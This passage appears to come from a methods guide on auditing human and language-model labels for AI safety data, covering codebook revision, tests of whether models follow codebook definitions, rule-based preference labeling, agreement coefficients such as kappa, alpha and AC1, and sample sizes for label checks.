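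New items should come from the same kind of material as the old ones. Webb and colleagues applied one version of their codebook to 92 responses and the next to 44 new ones, but the second set also included responses from students in a summer research program. A change in agreement from one version to the next could therefore come from the new wording or from the added students.

Once a pilot meets the standard set in advance, the team freezes the codebook by giving it a version number and making no further changes during the main coding. If coders started excusing warnings about hazards halfway through, the two halves of the audit would measure different things, and their results could not be meaningfully combined. If the main coding reveals a serious defect, the team has to issue a new version and recode every item the change could affect.

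### What a trained team leaves unwritten

Tai and Li cite Hunter's codebook for summit speeches. The trained team scored 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient, while newcomers with only the released text scored about 0.43.

Tai and Li found a passage that may account for some of the gap. A clarification under the entry for descriptive statements, which claim no credit and assign no blame, includes wishes for the future, such as that Europe "must" or "should" do something. But elsewhere in the coding guidance, leaders can claim credit for future actions as well as past ones. A promise that the speaker's government will secure a better deal for the country therefore fits both entries. Coders who train together have to agree on one reading of such sentences, and after that they don't need to look up the rule. Newcomers have to guess which entry applies, and some will choose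 differently from the team.

The two groups were different people, and the comparison didn't control for their skill or knowledge of European politics, which may explain some of the gap. Hunter's thesis describes a reliability check by native speakers of each language, who would pick up shades of meaning that others might miss. Still, the higher figure describes the codebook as used by people who had trained on it, and someone who downloads the text doesn't get that training.

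A language model, like an outside reader, has only the written codebook, without the training sessions that the original coders had. A team that wants to publish its codebook or give it to a model should therefore run one more pilot before freezing the text, using coders who didn't help write it and can't ask questions. Agreement among these coders shows how well the written rules work on their own better than agreement among trained coders does.

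### Auditing the codebook itself

Tai and Li's November 2026 audit uses a language model's mistakes to find weak passages in a codebook. It needs documents with reference labels, divided into a development set for finding problems and a held-out set for testing the revisions.

1. The auditors run the model on the development set and look for weak categories. For each category they calculate precision, the share of the model's assignments to it that match the reference labels, and recall, the share of the documents that belong to it that the model found. They combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They flag a category whose F1 is clearly the lowest, and the category with the largest gap between precision and recall if chance is unlikely to explain the gap.
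2. They tabulate the reference labels against the model's labels to see which categories the model mixes up with the flagged ones.
3. They read five documents for each pattern of errors, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear, and decide where the fault lies.
4. They rewrite an entry only if the same flawed clause turns up in most of the documents they read. They change one entry at a time and keep a log.
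5. They run the old and new versions on the held-out set with the same model and settings. The results can't influence the wording, because the auditors have already fixed it.

The third step sorts errors by what the auditors should do about them:

| Source of the error | What the auditors find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The written rule clearly supports the reference label | Leave the codebook alone and improve the prompt or the model |
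| Reference-label issue | The rule supports the model's answer, or similar documents have conflicting reference labels | Record the problem and recheck the labels |
| Codebook defect | The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it without changing the concept | Rewrite the entry |
| Substantive issue | Only a new criterion would settle the case | Refer it to an expert on the subject |

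Auditors of preference pairs would need to add two more rows, for faulty items and for real differences of judgment.

Tai and Li first tried the audit on the Pakistan codebook, which has twelve categories, with Llama-3.3-70B as the coder. The weakest category was "other", with an F1 of 0.40. The model labeled only 42% of the reports in that category correctly and mislabeled 30% as assassinations.

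Two clauses caused the problem. The codebook defined "other" mainly as whatever was "not easily categorized", which gave coders little positive reason to choose it. The definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended it to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. The new version allows "other" only when the report contains too little about the attacker and the victim, or when the event fits no other category. A body with bullet wounds now counts as an assassination only if the report shows that someone singled the victim out.

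On the 1,045 held-out reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.03 to 0.19. F1 for "riot" rose from 0.73 to 0.77 although nobody had edited its entry, probably because the model now labeled fewer riots as "other". The gain for assassinations was small enough to be due to chance. Average F1 across the twelve categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, partly because the model now found 26% of the government attacks on civilians, down from 33%.

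Tai and Li had deliberately left the rule for that last category unchanged because the reference labels were inconsistent. Of six very similar reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts or houses, three were labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants. The model labeled all six as attacks on combatants. Rewriting the rule to reproduce the reference labels would have raised the score but made the codebook worse.

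The second test used Hunter's codebook. The model labeled 70 statements in the development set as descriptive, but the reference labels put 29 of them in other categories. Tai and Li added two sentences to resolve the conflict over "must" and "should". Under the new rule, a wish for the future is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 held-out statements, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65, and average F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.68. F1 for descriptive statements fell slightly because the model missed more of them.

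A repair to a codebook may help one model but not another. The changes to the Pakistan codebook also helped Gemma-4-31B. But a rule that Tai and Li wrote to fix Gemma's main problem with Hunter's codebook raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03. A team that switches models partway through a project should therefore retest its codebook.

The held-out set must be large enough to show an improvement. If new wording corrects d out of n documents and introduces no new errors, the gain is d/n and its standard error is roughly (√d)/n, so the gain is √d standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, √d should be about 2.8, which requires about eight corrected documents. If an error affects 8% of a category, the auditors need about 100 held-out documents from that category.

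A higher F1 on held-out documents means that the model reproduces the reference labels more often with the new wording. Tai and Li point out that this does not establish that the new rule is right, and they suggest a stronger test in which independent people apply both versions. For Hunter's codebook, that test would show whether adding two sentences can raise newcomers above 0.43.

### Do models follow the rules or the category names?

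A model may give the right answer without using the codebook. "Protest" and "riot" are ordinary words, so a model can often apply them without being given a definition. This becomes a problem when projects define the same word differently. One American project counts rallies in support of a politician as protests, while a widely used scheme for coding world events excludes them. A model that relies on the word's ordinary meaning would label these rallies the same way for both projects.

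Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. Four need no reference labels. They check whether the model uses only the permitted categories, can match a definition to its name, can label the codebook's own examples, and gives the same answers when the entries are reordered. In a fifth test, they add a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, then add a mention of an elephant to the document. The last two tests replace the category names with neutral codes or swap them, so that the model has to use the definitions.

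On the Pakistan codebook, two models with seven and eight billion parameters did poorly with the elephant rule and got worse when the names changed. One scored higher when given only the category names than when given names and definitions. It also labeled a manifesto passage about education spending as support for welfare, although the welfare entry explicitly excluded education. Both models are more than two years old and far weaker than today's best.

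He and colleagues (2026) also experimented with small models and found that accuracy can hide unstable coding. Reversing the order of the entries in the richer codebook changed 21.2% of the answers and which items the models got right, yet accuracy stayed almost the same (61.9% before and 62.5% after). Scores were very low when the researchers swapped the category names, but this is hard to interpret because their prompts still used some of the original names in the old sense. He and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't isolate the effect of familiar names. They also did not give human coders the same altered codebooks, and people might be sensitive to order too.

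Tai and Li's results for the larger Llama model are more mixed. When they hid the category names in the Pakistan codebook, average F1 fell only from 0.72 to 0.69, but F1 for "other" dropped from 0.40 to 0.24. F1 for "riot" rose from 0.67 to 0.80, so the familiar word seems to have interfered with the model's use of the codebook's definition. Hiding the names in Hunter's codebook changed little.

None of these experiments shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave, but the tests are easy to repeat. The invented team could rename "harmful" as "category 1", shuffle the entries, and run its model again on the pilot items. If the ibuprofen response changed from harmful to harmless, or the warning about cleaners changed from harmless to harmful, the team would know that the model's answers did not depend only on the written definition.

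### A codebook that a program can apply

Asking a model narrower questions and having a program apply the rules is another way to keep the model from replacing the rules with its own concept of harm. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) does this with a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling. A language model fills in ten attributes for each prompt and response. Eight fixed rules turn the attributes into a verdict on the response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which of two responses is preferred.

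Six of the attributes describe the prompt. The model assigns a topic and records whether the user frames the request as study, history or fiction, asks for a specific method, or asks for ordered steps. The other four record whether the response refuses, gives substantive information, includes caveats, or points to sources of help. None of the rules uses the caveats attribute. The table rearranges the rules by type of request:

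| Request, as recorded in the attributes | If the response refuses | If the response gives substantive information |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, no method or steps, framed as study, history or fiction | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
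| Sensitive topic, no method or steps, no such framing | No verdict, except that a refusal about self-harm that offers resources is justified | No verdict |
| Outside the listed topics | No verdict | No verdict |

A response that neither refuses nor gives useful information counts as partial compliance, whatever the request. The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. A pair gets no label if both responses have the same verdict or either has no verdict.

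Because the rules are formal, a program can check them on every possible combination of inputs. Ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes allow 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations. Lyu and Rahmani proved that no combination triggers two rules with different verdicts and found 476 that trigger no rule. The method produced labels for 465 of 481 candidate pairs, and anyone with the stored attributes can recompute every label without calling the model again. An ordinary codebook doesn't allow this, because coders usually record only the code and not their reasons for choosing it.

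The label for the question about household cleaners still depends heavily on the attributes the model records. If the model records a chemistry topic, no special framing and no request for a method or steps, no rule covers the question and the pair gets no label. If the model wrongly records a request for steps, an answer counts as harmful compliance and the label favors a refusal. If it records the topic as benign, the label favors the answer. A program can reproduce all three outcomes exactly, but this doesn't help in choosing among them.

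This kind of mistake is common. Lyu and Rahmani compared the attributes the model assigned to 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people, excluding ties and unusable outputs. The model matched the people 76% of the time on whether a prompt requested ordered steps, and in all 43 of its mistakes it recorded a request where the people did not. It matched them 78% of the time on study framing, where 36 of its 37 mistakes were also false positives. Under the instructions, an informational tone alone did not count as study framing, so the model may have failed to apply an exclusion rule, much as the older models did. But the raters did not all use the same form for that question, which may explain some of the mismatch.

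No human checked the four response attributes. One of them is defined too broadly, because "substantive information" covers both dangerous instructions and safe alternatives. A response that steers a risky request toward something harmless can therefore still count as harmful compliance.

The labels also depend on which model fills in the prompt attributes. When Lyu and Rahmani switched to GLM-4.5-Air, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared. An auditor can use the stored attributes to trace each reversal to the answer that caused it, then have a person check that answer against the prompt.

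## How is agreement between coders measured?

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items on which coders give the same code. If two coders in the hypothetical audit judge 200 responses for harm and give the same code to 190 of them, their observed agreement is 95%. High observed agreement doesn't guarantee careful coding, because two coders who marked every response "not harmful" without reading any of them would reach 100%.

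An agreement coefficient compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories. The main coefficients share a formula but differ in their definition of chance agreement.

### Two batches with the same observed agreement

Suppose the coders judge two batches of 200 responses. The first comes from ordinary use, where harmful responses are rare. The second comes from prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful responses.

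| | Both say harmful | Both say not harmful | Only the first coder says harmful | Only the second coder says harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 4 | 186 | 5 | 5 |
| Second batch | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |

The coders disagreed on ten responses in each batch, so observed agreement is 95% in both. But of the responses that at least one coder marked as harmful, the two agreed on only 4 of 14 in the first batch and 95 of 105 in the second.

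### The common formula and Cohen's kappa

Let O be observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance. The coders' agreement beyond chance is O − E. The most it could be is 1 − E, which they would reach by agreeing on everything. Dividing one by the other gives the common form:

coefficient = (O − E) / (1 − E)

The result is 1 when coders agree on every item, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

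Cohen's kappa, which is for two coders, calculates chance agreement as if each coder assigned codes at their own usual rate, independently of the other's choices. If the first coder labels a share a of the items "harmful" and the second labels a share b, then chance agreement is E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With more than two categories, E is found by multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding up the products.

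In the first batch, each coder marks nine of the 200 responses (4.5%) as harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" on 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.2% of the responses and "not harmful" on 0.955 × 0.955 = 91.2%, so E, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.914. That is about 183 responses. The coders agree on 190 (95%), which is seven more than expected by chance, when the most they could gain is 17, and kappa is 0.42. In the second batch, each coder says "harmful" half the time, so E is 0.50 and kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.90.

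### More than two coders

Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of coders per item. It measures observed agreement by comparing coders in pairs. If two of three coders call a response harmful and the third does not, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the response scores one third. O is the average of these scores. E comes from pooling all the coders' codes, finding each category's share, and adding up the squares of those shares.

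With two coders, Fleiss' kappa gives the same result as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Both differ from Cohen's kappa when the coders use the categories at different rates. Suppose two coders label 200 responses. They agree that 60 are harmful and 60 are not, and disagree on the other 80. If each coder labels 40 of those 80 "harmful", Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa are both 0.20. If the first coder labels all 80 "harmful", Scott's pi stays at 0.20 but Cohen's kappa rises to 0.31, although the first coder is now consistently stricter. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw in Cohen's kappa, because a consistent difference between coders is itself evidence of unreliability.

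### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet argued for a different model of chance agreement in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). In this model, two coders are each certain about some items and guess the others by flipping a fair coin. When at least one of them guesses on an item, they agree half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is half the share of those items.

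Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from the codes. An even split between the categories may be a sign of guessing, while a very uneven split suggests that coders mostly knew the answer. If p is the average share of "harmful" codes, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at an even split and close to 0 when "harmful" codes are very rare. E is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). With k categories, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by k − 1.

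Under the model, somebody guessed on 17% of the responses in the first batch, so E is 0.086 and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) = 0.95. For the second batch, E is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The disagreement form, 1 − (1 − O) / (1 − E), equals the common form, (O − E) / (1 − E). Counting disagreements lets an analyst treat some as worse than others, which is useful for ordered scales.

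Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two coders and two categories. Let n be the total number of codes, n₀ and n₁ the number of codes in each category, and d the number of items on which the coders disagree. Then

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

The first batch has 400 codes, 18 "harmful" and 382 "not harmful", with ten disagreements, so alpha is 1 − (399 × 10) / (382 × 18) = 0.42. The second batch also has 400 codes and ten disagreements, but its codes are split evenly between the two labels, so alpha is 1 − (399 × 10) / (200 × 200) = 0.90.

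The n − 1 comes from alpha's definition of chance as drawing two codes at random, without replacement, from all the codes the coders assigned. It makes alpha noticeably different from Scott's pi only in small samples. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two coders agree on six items out of ten, and alpha is 0.095, while Scott's pi would be 0.048.

With two coders and unordered categories, alpha approaches Scott's pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, mistakenly states that alpha with two coders and no missing codes is equivalent to Cohen's kappa. For the 80 one-sided disagreements above, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31.

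Alpha also works when some coders have skipped some items. It compares every pair of codes on the same item and divides each pair's weight by the number of codes on that item minus one. An item with four codes therefore has a total weight of four, although its codes form twelve ordered pairs. Items with only one code are excluded. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four coders judge 12 items but skip seven of the 48 judgments. One of the remaining 41 codes is the only one on its item, so alpha is calculated from the other 40 and is 0.743.

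Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when some coders haven't coded every response. This is convenient for a team that divides its work among several coders, but the result can be trusted only if the missing codes are unrelated to how hard the responses are to code. If coders skip the responses they find hard, alpha will be too high. The same happens if the auditors treat "cannot tell" as a missing code, because a response that one coder called harmful and the other couldn't judge then doesn't count as a disagreement.

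### The dispute over rare categories

The last two rows of the table show specific agreement, which is agreement within one category. For "harmful", it is twice the number of responses that both coders marked as harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" codes. In the first batch, this is 8/18.

| Measure | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.90 |
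| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "not harmful" | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Statisticians call the combination of high observed agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Those who favor AC1 argue that kappa understates agreement on skewed data. The coders made the same number of conflicting judgments in both batches, so it seems odd to rate their work so differently because one batch contained fewer harmful responses. Kappa's model of chance agreement also seems unrealistic, since coders are more likely to be sure about most responses and guess on a few than to assign codes at a fixed rate without reading.

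Kappa is uninformative in extreme cases. When only one coder uses a single category throughout, kappa is always zero, however often the two coders agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models? (2026)* reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who gave the same score to 13 of 14 models. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters matched on all 14 models, but the formula can't produce that value. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if both raters used only one category. *Whose Safety? (2026)*, a study of the AI safety literature, correctly reports kappa as undefined for a set of papers that all belonged to one category by design.

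In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) reply that AC1 and kappa measure different things. AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent coders would disagree if each used a category at rate p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As a result, when a category becomes rarer and observed agreement stays fixed, kappa falls but AC1 rises.

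AC1 can also be high when the codes have no relation to each other. In an example from Vach and Gerke, two coders each label 90% of the items "positive" and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In the first batch, if each coder marked nine responses as harmful with no overlap, they would still agree on the other 182, and AC1 would be 0.90.

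Simple algebra settles much of this for a safety audit. If both coders use "harmful" at the same rate p and disagree on a share d of the responses, then:

- kappa = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))
- agreement on "harmful" = 1 − d / (2p)
- AC1 = 1 − d / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

As harm becomes rarer, 1 − p approaches 1, and kappa approaches the agreement on "harmful". AC1 approaches the observed agreement, 1 − d. The low kappa in the first batch therefore mostly reflects real disagreement about which responses are harmful, while AC1 adds almost nothing to the 95% observed agreement that the auditors already had.

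AC1 can still be useful. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which it varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They treat the coefficients as answers to different questions, and advise researchers to choose the main one before seeing the results and report at least one other for comparison. Vach and Gerke also leave open whether AC1 has a role of its own. However, researchers shouldn't use a low kappa as a reason to replace it with AC1.

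### Agreement on the harmful category

A safety audit should report agreement on "harmful" separately because developers will act on the harmful responses. In the first batch, both coders' labels give the same estimate, that 4.5% of the company's responses are harmful. But if the company removed the nine responses that one coder labeled harmful, it would remove five that the other coder considered harmless.

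An overall figure can hide this in other kinds of data too. For *REDACTIONBENCH*, a benchmark for removing private information from documents, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to mark what should be removed. The participants matched the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the information that must always be removed, 94.1% of the text that is safe to keep, and 47.7% of the information that is private only in some contexts. These figures compare people with reference labels rather than with each other, but agreement between two coders can be broken down by category in the same way.

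Agreement on one category makes no allowance for chance. This hardly matters when the category is rare, because coders who marked 4.5% of the responses at random would reach only about 0.045. In the second batch, however, random coders would reach 0.50. Auditors should therefore publish the four counts along with the coefficients, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Preference strength and other ordered codes

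Coders might rate preference strength on a scale from 1 (the first response is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). A coder who chooses 1 and a coder who chooses 2 nearly agree, but the basic coefficients count this as a complete disagreement.

Weighted kappa gives two coders partial credit when their codes are close, and AC2 extends AC1 in the same way. *PrivDev (2026)*, which maps kinds of personal data to a standard vocabulary, calculates AC2 with quadratic weights. The credit for a pair of codes is 1 minus the square of the ratio between their distance and the length of the scale. Alpha instead multiplies each disagreement by a squared distance. That distance is the difference between the two values if the scale has equal steps, but for ranks without known distances it depends on how many codes lie between them.

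Alpha can change considerably depending on whether the codes are treated as unordered categories or as ranks. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five coders who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-grade scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 with the grades treated as unordered categories and 0.76 with them treated as ranks, because most disagreements were only one rank apart. In Krippendorff's example with missing codes, the same change raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.815. Auditors should choose the version that fits the scale before they see which one gives the higher alpha.

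Partial credit causes a problem on a preference scale because the preferred response changes at the middle of the scale. Suppose that on an eight-point scale, 4 means the first response is slightly better and 5 means the second is. Quadratic weights give 98% credit to coders who choose 4 and 5, although they prefer different responses, but only 82% to coders who choose 5 and 8, who prefer the same one. If developers then convert the grades to a binary choice, the first disagreement reverses the label and the second has no effect. An audit of graded preferences therefore needs separate agreement figures for which response coders prefer and how strongly they prefer it.

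### Several codes on one response

A response can involve more than one kind of harm. If a codebook lists ten kinds and lets coders tick all that apply, one coder might tick "weapons" and "dangerous substances" while the other ticks only "dangerous substances". They agree on nine of the ten boxes, or 90%. Counting only the boxes that at least one of them ticked, they agree on one of two, or 50%.

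The first method, Hamming agreement, counts every box that both coders left empty as agreement. This makes sense if the coders really considered each kind of harm, but a long list of irrelevant categories will raise the score. Menzner and Leidner compare this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck, since viewers who disagree about which of the two it shows will still agree that it isn't any other animal.

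In one worked example, three annotators checked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias. Hamming agreement was 0.91 and AC1 was 0.90, but a coefficient with a chance model like that of Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 kinds. Leaving those out lowered AC1 to 0.65 but didn't change the other coefficient. Four sentences are too few to judge the annotators, but the example shows how much AC1 can depend on categories that nobody used.

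Menzner and Leidner also prove that the overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each category. In the version that resembles Fleiss' kappa, each category is weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is its prevalence. A kind of harm found in 1% of the responses counts about a twenty-fifth as much as one found in half of them. Coders could disagree about every case of a rare and very serious harm and hardly change the overall figure. An audit with several harm codes should therefore report prevalence and agreement for each one, and say whether coders had to consider every category for every response.

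### Where the thresholds come from

Under Krippendorff's standard, the best known in content analysis, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. The original coders of the summit speeches scored 0.78, just below the threshold for reliable data, and the newcomers scored about 0.43, far below the minimum even for tentative conclusions.

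The two numbers come from a 1969 study of violence on American television. The researchers, who included Krippendorff, decided to report variables only if their reliability was above 0.8 and to use those between 0.67 and 0.8 with caution. They did not derive the numbers from a theory of how much unreliability is acceptable when drawing a conclusion. Other researchers adopted them, and they became a convention. Krippendorff himself advises setting the minimum according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

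Many papers on language data instead use a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch devised for kappa, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, applied the scale to AC1 in a study of psychiatric diagnoses, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, and many others have since done the same. Vach and Gerke object to this because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa. On the first batch, the coders' agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

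Even with alpha, a fixed threshold is much harder to reach for a rare category. Coders can disagree on 20 of 200 responses and still reach 0.80 when codes are divided as in the second batch, but on only three when they are divided as in the first. A team that applied the 0.80 rule to every code would tend to drop the rare harms first, which may be the ones it most needs to measure. For those codes, the team would do better to find out why the coders disagree and to report the result with its uncertainty.

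### Confidence intervals and sample size

A coefficient from 200 responses is a very rough estimate when the category is rare. By the usual large-sample formulas, the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.12 to 0.71 in the first batch and 0.84 to 0.96 in the second. The interval for agreement on "harmful" in the first batch is about as wide, from 0.16 to 0.73. AC1 has a narrow interval, 0.91 to 0.98, because it depends mostly on the many harmless responses.

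The first batch therefore can't show whether the coders' reliability is very poor or acceptable. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 800 responses would halve it, and a margin of 0.10 either way would take roughly 1,700. The number of harmful responses limits precision, and the first batch has only 14 that either coder marked as harmful.

Rules of thumb for sample size can mislead for this reason. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee implants, took its sample size from a published table, which called for 59 scans to give a 90% chance of showing that kappa differs from 0.50. Each coder would find about three harmful responses in a sample of 59 like those in the first batch.

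The double-coded responses must also be a random sample of the data the conclusion is about, as Hayes and Krippendorff require. If a team adds responses that a filter flags as suspicious, it has to weight each response in the sample by the number of responses it represents in the full data.

Bootstrapping is a general way to calculate an interval. The auditors draw 200 responses at random from their 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Whose Safety?* used 2,000 such draws and kept each group of papers at its original share of the sample. The method also gives the probability that the true value is below a required minimum. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff found an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for alpha, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 0.80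 and a 1% probability that it was below 0.70.

However, Hayes and Krippendorff drew pairs of ratings rather than whole articles. Ratings of the same article depend on each other, so their confidence interval may be too narrow. Drawing whole responses with all their codes avoids this problem. Auditors should also check which variance formula their software uses. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa, which several statistics packages use, isn't valid for confidence intervals.

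Agreement between coders needs to be close enough to perfect for the labels' intended purpose. Papers sometimes report a test showing that agreement is significantly better than chance, but this is little evidence that it is close enough, because even poor coders usually do better than chance.

### What high agreement cannot show

All of these coefficients assume that the coders worked independently. Suppose the two coders discuss their ten disagreements in the first batch before anyone calculates agreement, and settle eight, four as harmful and four as not harmful. Observed agreement rises to 99% and kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.88, although the codebook is the same and two new coders would presumably disagree as often as before. Discussion is a good way to settle final codes, but auditors should calculate agreement from the codes each person gave beforehand. Showing both coders the original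 label would also inflate agreement.

Independent coders can also make the same mistake, which no agreement coefficient will reveal. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, proves this for yes-or-no codes. In the proof, each code starts as the right answer. An error that all coders share may reverse it, and so may an error of the coder's own. Comparing two coders cancels out the right answer and the shared error, so only their individual errors affect how often they disagree.

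Gun also measured how common such errors were in one project. Four language models read passages from 15,600 annual company reports and recorded whether each report stated a numerical limit that lenders had imposed, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full and found a limit in 16 of the 220 sampled reports for which all four models had answered no. After weighting for how Gun drew the sample, that is about 5% of the unanimous negatives. All 16 mistakes came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which clauses the prompt told them to record. The models that read the full reports may also have missed some limits.

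Changing one of those shared rules had almost no effect on agreement. When Gun also counted limits stated in documents attached to the reports, the share of reports with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

Human coders can share a rule too, like the three who treated every mention of a dose as a danger sign. If auditors adjudicate only the responses where the coders disagree with each other or with the original label, they won't review a harmful response that both coders and the original annotator marked safe. They can guard against this by having an expert who didn't write the codebook recheck a random sample of the responses on which everyone agreed. If the expert finds no mistakes in a sample of 100, the auditors can rule out a shared mistake rate above about 3% with 95% confidence.

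## How many labels must be checked, and how should they be chosen?

The number of labels auditors need to check depends on whether they want to estimate a dataset's error rate or decide whether to accept a batch of labels. To report that about 3% of the labels are wrong, they need to check enough of them to keep the margin of error small. To decide whether a vendor's latest batch is good enough to use, they can often check fewer, because they only need to tell good batches from bad ones. In both cases, they have to draw the labels at random.

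### Exact intervals

The textbook 95% interval for an error rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of labels checked and p is the share of them that are wrong. The formula assumes that estimates from many samples would form a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when errors are rare. If 2 labels out of 100 are wrong, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. If 300 labels contain no errors, its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the rest of the dataset has no errors.

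Checking one more label can make the textbook 95% interval for an error rate much less reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the textbook interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 labels but only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples contain exactly one error, which puts the interval's upper limit just above 0.5% with 591 labels and just below it with 592.

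The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson proposed in 1934, uses the probability of each possible number of errors instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the error rate at which a sample of the same size would contain this many errors or fewer 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which such a sample would contain this many errors or more 2.5% of the time. For 2 errors in 100 labels, the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%.

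The calculation is simplest when the auditors find nothing. If 1% of a large dataset's labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So after 300 checks without an error, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, that still leaves room for 200 wrong labels. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same limit for any large sample without errors. (The two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.2%, because it allows only a 2.5% risk on that side.)

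Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval is the best choice. It contains the true rate more than 95% of the time, so it is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) do too. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, they simulated tests of language models and found that the textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Klie and colleagues, in their study of sampling for annotation, recommend the exact interval because they would rather check slightly too many labels than too few. The choice makes little difference to an audit. For 2 errors in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, and the exact interval has almost the same upper limit.

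### How many checks an estimate needs

The textbook formula is good enough for rough planning. Rearranged, it gives the sample size as

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate the auditors expect and m is the margin they want. For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, n is 456. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many checks, about 1,825. In their survey of dataset papers, Klie and colleagues use the figure of 456 to support their advice to check at least 500 labels, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. If the true rate turns out to be 10%, the same 456 checks give a margin of about 2.8 points, so a cautious team plans for the highest rate it thinks likely.

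The size of the dataset has little effect on the number of checks needed, unless the sample covers a large part of the dataset. The 456 checks fall to 446 for a dataset of 20,000 labels and to about 313 for a batch of 1,000. Some dataset creators in the survey instead checked a fixed percentage, such as 5%, which would require 1,000 checks for the large dataset, more than twice as many as necessary, and only 50 for the small batch.

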